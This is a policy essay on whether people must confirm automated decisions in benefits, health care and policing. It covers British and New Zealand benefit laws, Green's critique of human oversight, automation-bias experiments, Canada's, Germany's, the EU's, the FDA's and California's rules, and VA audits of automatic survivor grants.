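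The new Act changes less for benefits than it seems to, because a section of the Social Security Act 1998 headed *Use of computers* already lets a computer make a benefit decision, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation. Article 22 already allowed for such laws. The new Act probably matters more to public bodies that had no such law. Decisions about disability benefits often depend on medical evidence, so the new Act's tighter limits on the use of health data will cover many of them.

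The main risk for claimants is that they have to request human intervention themselves, and none of the Act's safeguards keeps a payment going while they wait. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* (2026) notes that organisations have also had to follow a statutory procedure for data-protection complaints since 19 June 2026. They have 30 days just to acknowledge a complaint, which is a long time for a family without income.

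The Act also lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement. A future government could therefore change which decisions count as automated without passing a new Act.

### New Zealand's benefit law

New Zealand has gone further with its Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026, which lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to make "any decision" under specified provisions. Louise Upston, the minister for social development, said in the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that the ministry makes millions of decisions a year and would automate only straightforward ones that need no discretion. She expected fewer delays and errors, and less debt for claimants. The systems apply fixed rules and don't use generative AI.

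The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), a disclosure statement for Parliament, sets out how the annual reviews work. The ministry shows claimants the information it holds and normally gives them at least 20 working days to respond. If they confirm the information, the software usually continues the benefit. If they report a change, a staff member looks at the case. If they don't answer, the software suspends the benefit, and after eight weeks without a response the ministry cancels it. People on the state pension or a veteran's pension have two years before cancellation.

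The Act also changes what happens when a claimant's child turns 18 and the claimant doesn't reply to the ministry's letter. The ministry used to assume that the child was still dependent and keep them on the benefit until the end of the year. Now it removes the child unless the claimant confirms that the child is still in education and not financially independent. The ministry expects this to save about NZ$20.5 million over five years, and says it is the only policy in the bill that will save money.

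Some of that saving will come from children who really have left school, but some may come from parents who missed a letter. The ministry considered having an official check every case instead. It accepted that this might make decisions more careful and payments more accurate, but objected that staff would spend their time on large volumes of low-value work.

The ministry had already been using software to suspend and cancel benefits under review powers that Parliament had made discretionary. A similar mismatch between law and software made the Australian cancellations unlawful. Australia paused its cancellations, whereas New Zealand made the reviews mandatory and authorised the software. The change gives the automation a firmer legal basis, but it doesn't help a claimant who had a good reason for not replying.

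Helen White, a Labour MP, complained that the description of the problem the bill was meant to solve was blacked out in the published impact statement. Many of the deletions are marked with the exemption for legal advice. Ricardo Menéndez March of the Green Party called the bill a "carte blanche expansion". He and others pointed to Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded repayments from benefit recipients and that an inquiry linked to suicides. Oriini Kaipara of Te Pāti Māori doubted the promised safeguards because the ministry had treated Māori and disabled claimants unfairly before.

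The government passed the bill under urgency, without public submissions. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the breadth of the new power. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) objects that the ministry can rewrite the main safeguard, its own standard for automated decisions, whenever it likes. This is somewhat overstated, since the new law specifies what the standard must address and whom the ministry must consult. But the ministry still writes the standard and determines which decisions count as straightforward.

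According to Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* (2026), the ministry must tell claimants when it has automated a decision, and a person will carry out any review they request. Getting a person to intervene can be hard. CCS Disability Action describes a man who spent about a year trying to stop automated notices about job opportunities for his wife, who has young-onset dementia. Staff agreed that the notices were automated and told him they were hard to interrupt.

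The bill became law on 4 June, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). Repeal looks unlikely for now because the governing National Party was on course to keep power after November's election, according to Reuters' *New Zealand court rules government's pay equity overhaul violated women's rights* (2026). The Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m* reports that the ministry wrongly suspended more than 30,000 payments after an earlier change to its reviews, but the ministry has still gone ahead.

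The Ministry of Social Development's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) approved an automated system from 1 July for two benefits paid to people who look after children whose parents have died or can't care for them. The software applies exceptions that Parliament has allowed, continues the benefit if the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the carer doesn't respond in time. In its impact statement, the ministry had warned that some carers might be unable to reply by the deadline, and promised extensions and exemptions so that the children wouldn't suffer. But the ministry can grant an extension only if it knows that a carer needs more time, and it may not find out until the payment has stopped.

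## The view that a duty to confirm gives false assurance

Supporters of confirming first and of acting first both rely on a person to recognise a wrong output, before or after it takes effect. Some researchers doubt that people can do this reliably. They think a duty to confirm can do harm, because it makes a poor system look safe enough to use and leaves junior staff to take the blame when it fails.

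### Green's argument

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case for this view in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that staff may use their own judgement, and seven demand that human involvement be "meaningful". He found the documents by searching recent laws, academic writing and news reports, so the numbers don't show how common each approach is worldwide.

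Green argues that none of these approaches works. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official approve every output, although the SCHUFA judgment has since made this harder in the EU. A right to human review afterwards doesn't help much either, because many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for it, and those who do ask have already been harmed. This objection applies to the new British and New Zealand laws.

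He argues that leaving the decision to staff fails because people are bad at judging when to overrule a program. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were right about three times as often as they really were. American judges often overrule a program's recommendation to release a defendant, and several studies found that they were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

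Green doesn't think guidelines on meaningful involvement solve this. Judges already have the authority to disagree with a program. Explaining how a program works can make people trust its recommendation more even when it is wrong, and people still defer to software after being trained and told to check it.

Green then argues that oversight rules make it easier to adopt flawed software. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider at sentencing a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court had doubts about such programs but relied on judges' discretion to address those doubts. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it may never change a sentence, and that the court's doubts still apply if it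 may.

Green argues that the rules also shift blame. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief later blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Green holds the chief and the software's suppliers more responsible, because they had given officers an unreliable tool.

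His evidence about reviewers is better than his evidence about legislators. To show that oversight rules bring flawed software into use, he would have to compare what agencies do with and without such rules. Australia's job-seeker penalties and New Zealand's benefit reviews both went ahead without anyone having to approve each decision, so governments don't need a confirmation rule to justify automation. Still, the Loomis judgment is a clear case of a court relying on human discretion to set aside doubts it should have resolved.

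### Institutional oversight

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify its plans before it uses an algorithm for important decisions. He doesn't want to remove the reviewer and let software decide alone.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm is suitable. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, suitability depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A well-tested algorithm can make most decisions that need little discretion. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people alone should decide. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

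Decisions on New Zealand's winter heating payment would probably be suitable for software, but the Australian cancellations would not, because the law requires officials to consider each job seeker's circumstances.

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants staff to oversee an algorithm must also show that they are able to do so. He suggests running experiments with members of the public, then with the people who would do the job, and continuing to monitor once the system is in use. In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and must win approval from the public or an elected body. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

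This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but the agency still writes the report, and outsiders may struggle to judge it. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) worked with eight municipal staff, ombudsmen and campaigners on a Dutch city's register entry for software that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for benefits. The entry described the caseworkers' discretion and the complaints procedure. The participants used their own knowledge to identify hazards that nobody could have seen from the entry alone, including wrongful decisions that claimants could not contest. New Zealand's partly blacked-out impact statement would have given the public even less information to judge by.

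### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Elish (2019) reached a similar conclusion about blame by studying accidents. *Moral Crumple Zones* argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level, and the operators wrongly concluded from other readings that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal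 with it.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane crashed within five minutes, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

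Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking down. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

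The operators in these cases made mistakes, and Elish doesn't deny it, but she objects that attention stopped with them. She gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software gave several cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, the technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer by the time the public heard of the accidents.

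If Elish is right, staff who confirm outputs are at greater risk of unfair blame in hospitals than in benefit offices. Wrongful benefit decisions tend to come to light slowly and in large numbers. The Australian cancellations did, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman blamed the department. A death on a ward is a single event, and the hospital's records show which nurse or doctor dismissed the alert. Elish's cases illustrate how people can be unfairly blamed but can't show how often this happens, because she chose them as illustrations and studied press coverage more than legal outcomes.

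### The early experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students steered a simple flight simulator with a joystick while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges were always right. The aid then missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

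Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. They made these errors even though they underestimated how often the aid's instructions were correct. Their average estimate was 82%, and the true figure was 94%.

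Students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it, though Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about modern cockpits. Students with the aid gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost about 6 on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, the aid would have stopped being useful once it was wrong about one event in five. That calculation counts every event equally, which would be a mistake if some, such as an engine fire, were much more serious than others.

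Better reviewers also wouldn't solve the problem of missed events, because a confirmation rule applies only when a program produces an output. If the program never flags a patient's sepsis, the reviewer has nothing to confirm.

Skitka's next experiment came close to testing a confirmation rule. Of its 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some that people tend to rely on such aids too much. Of six wrong instructions, the first group followed 3.84 on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the group told about over-reliance did reliably better. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member, though the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve.

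Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots, like the students, made both kinds of error. Telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, perhaps because they were already more careful. Some pilots also remembered seeing warning signs that had never appeared. An official who sincerely reports having checked a file may be mistaken in the same way.

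Green's own research with Yiling Chen concerned courts rather than cockpits. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they recruited 554 people online and showed each one descriptions of 25 real American defendants. The participants estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again before trial, and some first saw a statistical model's prediction. The model's advice improved their estimates, but the model alone was still more accurate. Participants could not tell when its predictions, or their own, were accurate. The advice also raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones.

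These participants had no legal training and never met a defendant. They also saw much the same facts as the model, so they had little to add. The study is good evidence against asking someone to improve a prediction using only the same file, but weaker evidence about an official who can telephone the person concerned.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Experts can also defer to wrong advice about material they know well. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

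Training about AI doesn't necessarily prevent this. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to judge AI answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as ordinary medical sources. For one group, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the group that saw the original recommendations. The difference on the three altered cases was probably about twice as large, since both groups saw the same advice on the other three.

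Doctors did much better in a simulation by researchers at Imperial College London, reported in *Evaluating the human safety net* (Festor and colleagues, 2023). In it, 38 intensive care doctors treated simulated patients while an AI system recommended doses, some of them unsafe. Most doctors promptly rejected the unsafe doses, and many said they would ask a senior colleague. Eye-tracking glasses showed that the doctors looked longer at the unsafe recommendations but didn't go back to the usual clinical information to check them. A few accepted an unsafe dose after a researcher playing a bedside nurse encouraged them to.

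In a related study of 19 intensive care doctors, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (2024), the Imperial team asked the doctors to choose a treatment before they saw the system's recommendation. The doctors paid no more attention to the system's explanations when the recommendation was unsafe, so the explanations don't seem to have helped them find the error.

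The Imperial doctors may have done better because a dangerous dose is easier to notice than a plausible wrong diagnosis. In the smaller study, they also had their own decision to compare with the system's. The studies differ in too many ways to say which factor mattered more. Even the encouraging simulation lacked the dozens of other alerts and patients that compete for attention on a real ward.

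### Officials and caseworkers

Evidence from public administration is more mixed than Green's summary suggests. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants an imaginary personnel decision about teachers, with a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert. They may have been wary because the experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. But two earlier experiments with about 1,500 members of the public also found that participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm.

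This doesn't show that civil servants catch errors. They may follow bad advice from a colleague just as readily. If so, a second official who sees the first one's opinion is not much of a safeguard.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent field experiment, which took place in the admissions office of a selective American university in 2021–22. The researchers built two similarly accurate models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission on a scale from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

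Where the scores differed, showing officers the higher one raised the admission rate by only 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. This suggests that the officers didn't simply follow the score. However, the results are also compatible with an effect of one percentage point, which would increase these applicants' chances by about a quarter, since the university admitted only about 4% of them.

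Lee and colleagues also warn that their result doesn't show the officers were overseeing the models. The officers may have considered the scores and discounted small differences, or largely ignored them. The university had presented the scores as a rough guide to which applications deserved an early look, so they were easy to ignore. Staff who see "suspend payment" on their screens can't ignore it as easily.

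A more direct test comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling the program could require a supervisor's approval. Later research that Lee and colleagues summarise found that the gap between Black and white children was 9% under the workers' decisions and would have been 20% under the algorithm alone.

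Human discretion can correct a program's bias, but it can also add to it. After Kentucky introduced a default based on risk scores, judges overruled it in favour of harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

### When people catch errors

Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. But the combination tended to do better when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. When judging a confirmation rule, it is therefore important to ask what the reviewer knows or can do that the program can't.

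Information separate from the automated output seems to matter most, but only if the reviewer uses it. The child-welfare workers could consider the details of the report behind the score. Skitka's students had perfectly reliable gauges but often ignored them, and the Pakistani doctors could have consulted medical references.

Reading a program's account of its own reasoning is a poor way to check its answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people who checked the work of an AI system that carries out tasks on websites. When people wrongly accepted an answer, they often said the steps had looked reasonable. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate, and it made them more confident in answers whose errors they missed. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants,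 but a benefits officer who reads a tidy summary of why a claimant seems to have left the country could easily make the same mistake.

Expertise helps, but even the most experienced of the radiologists erred in most cases where the suggestion was wrong. Relying on software may also weaken expertise. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after doctors began using AI to find growths. In procedures without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28% of the time before the change and 22% after. The study was not randomised, so other changes may explain some of the fall.

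The evidence on review time is weaker. In laboratory experiments that Lee and colleagues cite, people under time pressure relied heavily on the score they saw. None of the field studies here varied how long reviewers had, and the Pakistani doctors made many errors even with more than 12 minutes for each case. More time probably helps reviewers more when they can consult a separate source than when they can only reread the same output.

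Reviewers need the authority to refuse because they can't correct a decision they can't change. But the studies don't show that formal authority is enough. The American judges had wide authority and often used it badly, while the child-welfare workers overruled wrong scores even though doing so took an extra step. In the survey described earlier, many American nurses believed they had no right to refuse, which suggests another difficulty.

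Asking reviewers to decide before they see the output may also help. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of an algorithm's advice. A doctor can do this by examining the patient, but an official would need evidence about the claimant that didn't come from the match.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Managers often judge a review by its override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. A rate of 5% does not prove that the software is good, as the agency may conclude, or that staff approve everything, as critics may. In the following invented example, three offices each review 1,000 outputs and overrule 50.

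| Office | Wrong outputs | Overruled | Wrong outputs among those overruled | Wrong outputs that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 |

Offices A, B and C have the same override rate. Office A has good software and excellent reviewers. The reviewers in office B never change a correct decision, but they miss three-quarters of the software's errors. The reviewers in office C choose which decisions to override at random, so they change 47 or 48 that were right.

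A low override rate can have other causes too. Staff may overrule less often because each override needs a supervisor's signature, or because managers have already removed the doubtful cases. The number of travel matches that HMRC's staff dropped in the pilot, for example, doesn't show how many wrong matches they let through. A high override rate is no more reassuring, as the decisions of Kentucky's judges show.

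European and British guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the program too often. Green objects that this rewards disagreement whether or not it improves decisions. He thinks an agency should improve or stop using a program so unreliable that staff must regularly overrule it. An agency has to know the right answer in some cases to assess how well its reviewers judge them. It can, for instance, plant test cases or fully investigate a random sample of the outputs reviewers approve.

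## The view that only some effects need confirmation

Reviewers have little time and often miss errors, so many lawmakers want them to focus on the outputs that could do the most harm. On this view, a person must confirm an output if its effect would be severe, hard to undo or adverse to the person it affects, and software may act alone on the rest. Urgency usually counts against confirmation, because the check could come too late to help.

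These considerations can conflict. Giving a large volume of fluid to a patient with failing kidneys is dangerous and hard to undo, which favours a check, but it may also be urgent. Existing rules usually use a test based on one or two of these considerations, so stopping the same payment can need a person's approval under one test but not under another.

### Canada's impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a federal department to fill in a questionnaire before it uses a system to make or support decisions about the public. The score places the system in one of four levels according to its likely impact. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are usually brief and reversible. Level II decisions have moderate effects that are probably short-lived. Level III decisions have a high impact that can be difficult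 to reverse, and level IV decisions have a very high impact that is often permanent.

The directive's 2023 text allows software to make decisions at levels I and II without direct human involvement, but requires a person to make the final decision at levels III and IV. The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The government's *Progress on AI in government* lists changes to transparency, senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring, but none to the rule on human decisions.

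Canada's directive on automated decision-making also covers systems that only assist an officer, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by having an officer sign each decision. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

The scoring is the weakest part of the Canadian approach. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level depends partly on how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. The department that wants to use the software answers the questions itself. In published versions of the tool, level III starts at 51% of the maximum score, and a department that has taken enough precautions can deduct 15%. A project that scores 55% could therefore drop to level II, where nobody has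 to approve its decisions. Precautions such as testing and consultation may make a system more accurate, but they don't supply the reason a particular claimant missed an appointment.

An agency and a claimant may also judge reversibility differently. An agency can restart a payment within days of discovering a mistake, so it may rate a stopped payment as level II, but it can't undo an eviction that follows from the missed payments. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article, describes Omega Young, a cancer patient who missed an appointment because she was in hospital. She lost her benefits under Indiana's automated system and won her appeal the day after she died. An agency should therefore rate a decision by how long mistakes usually last before anyone corrects them, which may be much longer than the correction takes.

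The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the later amendment, proposed that departments document complaints, unexpected effects and the cases in which staff overrule a system, and use these records to find problems.

### Discretion in German law

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the law being applied leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Discretion means that the authority may choose what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of judgement is its leeway in deciding whether a vague condition, such as a candidate's suitability for a post, is met. The rule does not depend on the size of the effect, so software could impose a large fixed charge where a provision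 allows it but could not award a small discretionary grant.

This test would have prevented the Australian error, because software could not have kept cancelling payments once officials had discretion. But a government that wants to automate a decision can avoid the test by abolishing the discretion. New Zealand did something similar when it made its discretionary benefit reviews mandatory, and claimants lost the flexibility that the test is meant to protect.

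Most German social benefits come under a different law, the Social Code, which has a looser test. Section 31a of Book X allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must still consider relevant facts that the person reports and the automatic process would miss. That would help a job seeker who had been ill, if the form had space for an explanation and someone read it.

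### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article generally doesn't require anyone to approve each output.

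Remote biometric identification systems are the exception. They identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The exemption could therefore cover cases like the Detroit arrest, where a second opinion would have been most useful.

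The word "separately" is important because a second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's simulator experiments. Two reviewers who each compare the photographs before hearing the other's opinion should do better, although both could misjudge the same blurred image.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as benefit decisions and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

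Even then, many systems that harm claimants may fall outside the Act. Its definition of AI leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it would probably not cover a simple database match like HMRC's or a penalty system like Australia's.

### Alerts that leave no time to check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device, but Congress exempted some programs that advise clinicians. One condition of the exemption is that clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. FDA's final but non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency applies the exemption.

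Software for urgent decisions does not meet this condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. It intends to regulate a program that predicts heart trouble within 24 hours, but not one that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A program that detects sepsis and alerts staff is a medical device, as is one that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings.

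Under the FDA's earlier guidance, urgent software also failed a separate condition, that a program should support a clinician's judgement and not direct it. The agency removed most of that language in early January 2026, according to the National Law Review, which described one remaining reference as a possible oversight. A correction later that month deleted a leftover reference to urgent decisions. Sepsis alerts still count as devices because they fail the condition on independent review.

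Under the FDA's approach, if clinicians won't have time to question an alert, someone should test the software before a hospital relies on it. The guidance doesn't settle who must approve an antibiotic, and a hospital can still require a doctor's approval. But it gives hospitals a good reason not to treat a hurried approval as a substitute for testing.

### Automatic approvals and human refusals

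A fourth test is whether the effect is adverse. Software may approve a claim or a treatment by itself, but it must send a person any case it can't approve, as Social Security Scotland's software does. A wrong approval usually costs a public body or an insurer money, and it can spread that loss over many people. But a wrong refusal falls on one person, who is often badly placed to object and may know facts that would have changed the result.

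This test suits decisions about who gets something. It is less useful in deciding on treatment, because either starting or withholding treatment can kill the patient, and neither is clearly the favourable choice.

California applies the test to health insurers. Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Without the ban on delay, a program that never refused anyone could still send some patients to a much slower queue.

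The duty to consider the patient's history matters too. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the report was right, a rule that only required a doctor to make each refusal would not have helped, because doctors were already making them.

As The Contrarian points out, the US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 bars agencies from cutting off someone's benefits because of a computer match until they have verified the information and let the person respond. Agencies may act sooner if waiting would threaten public health or safety. HMRC's first rollout would have broken such a rule because it suspended payments before asking for proof.

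Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older and disabled people, began testing automated screening of requests for some treatments on 1 January 2026. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR), private companies in six states use AI to help check requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. When the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) announced the model in June 2025, it said that licensed clinicians would make every final decision that a request did not meet Medicare's requirements. As announced, WISeR therefore follows the rule that a person must confirm refusals. CMS also excluded emergency services and others where a long delay would put patients at substantial risk.

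The way the companies are paid makes this much less reassuring. They receive a share of what Medicare saves on care they find wasteful or inappropriate, adjusted for the quality of their work. The clinicians who decide on refusals therefore work for companies that can earn more by refusing. Such companies can discourage clinicians from making exceptions for patients, which supporters of human refusals assume a person will do more readily than a program. It would be better to pay reviewers the same whatever they decide.

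### Testing the rule on survivor benefits

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to families of veterans whose deaths were connected to their service. In 2026, a surviving spouse receives about $1,700 a month. Since about 2020, software has been able to read the death certificate and application, apply fixed rules, grant the claim and write to the family without human involvement. It sends staff any claim it can't grant, so it follows the rule on refusals.

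In the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), auditors examined 160 of roughly 8,100 automatic grants from September 2023 to August 2024 and found that the evidence supported most of them. This result is less alarming than the title of Public Radio East's report, *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026), suggests.

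| Problem | Grants affected in the sample of 160 | Estimate for all 8,119 grants |
|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | At least 7,969 |
| Letter left out findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | At least 7,020 |
| Internal summary listed conditions in the wrong order | 134 | About 6,493 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | About 418 |

The widely reported figure of 8,000 errors therefore counts defective decisions and letters. For wrong payments, the auditors' cautious minimums were 190 decisions and $2.7 million. Their central estimates were 418 decisions, about 5% of the total, and $6.7 million. These are very uncertain because they rest on nine cases, and the true number of wrong payments could plausibly be between 124 and 713. The $2.7 million includes underpayments, although Public Radio East describes all of it as overpayments.

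In one wrong grant, VA had linked a veteran's hypertension to his service, and his death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, which is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. The software treated the two as the same condition, and VA paid the family more than $22,000. The auditors, quoted in Task & Purpose, said VA would have needed a medical opinion to connect the two conditions. A trained official might have noticed the difference, though a hurried one could have missed it.

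The defective letters can matter even to someone whose claim succeeded. Findings in a survivor's favour bind VA in later decisions unless there is a clear error, but she can't rely on findings she hasn't been told about. Some of the payment errors also amounted to partial refusals of claims that had been granted. The software started some payments from the wrong date and failed to add money for survivors who needed a carer. A survivor can thus be told that her claim succeeded but be paid less than the law allows. She will struggle to notice if the letter doesn't say what evidence VA considered or when it arrived. A rule that a person must confirm refusals should therefore cover any award that gives people less than they claimed or may be entitled to.

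VA missed an early chance to fix the letters. In April 2020 an analyst reported that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The responsible office decided this was good enough because the letter would mention the application, and it closed the report the same month. Its later quality checks mainly checked whether the software had read the data correctly and reached the right result, so they did not test the letters against all the legal requirements.

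Having an official approve every grant would probably not have been the best remedy. The auditors did not measure how often staff made the same mistakes, and VA told them that staff often gave shorter explanations than its manual then required. Correcting the template once would fix thousands of letters. To reduce wrong payments, VA could send cases with a doubtful cause of death to staff and investigate a random sample of the rest.

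In the PACT Act of 2022, a law on veterans' benefits, however, Congress asked VA to explain how its plans for new technology would reflect several principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that staff should continue to approve claims. VA's lawyers considered these principles aspirational, not binding. In the plan it sent to Congress, VA did not disclose that software was already granting some claims without staff approval. That was a serious failure of candour, but the audit gives little reason to think that automatic grants are a bad idea in themselves.

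In an earlier review of another VA system, which automates burial benefits, the VA Office of Inspector General estimated that 83% of claims contained an error and that 16% led to underpayments totaling about $1.9 million. One cause, according to MeriTalk, was that the software rejected claims for transporting a veteran's remains when it should have passed them to staff. A rule requiring a person to confirm refusals would have stopped those rejections from taking effect automatically. The two systems pay different benefits, so their error rates aren't directly comparable.

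VA maintains that its automated survivor decisions meet all legal requirements, though it has promised better letters by the end of October 2026. The VA Office of Inspector General closed two of its three recommendations on 8 July 2026, including one for stricter quality checks. The main recommendation, that VA make the decisions and letters comply with the law, remained open.

### Who pays for a mistaken grant

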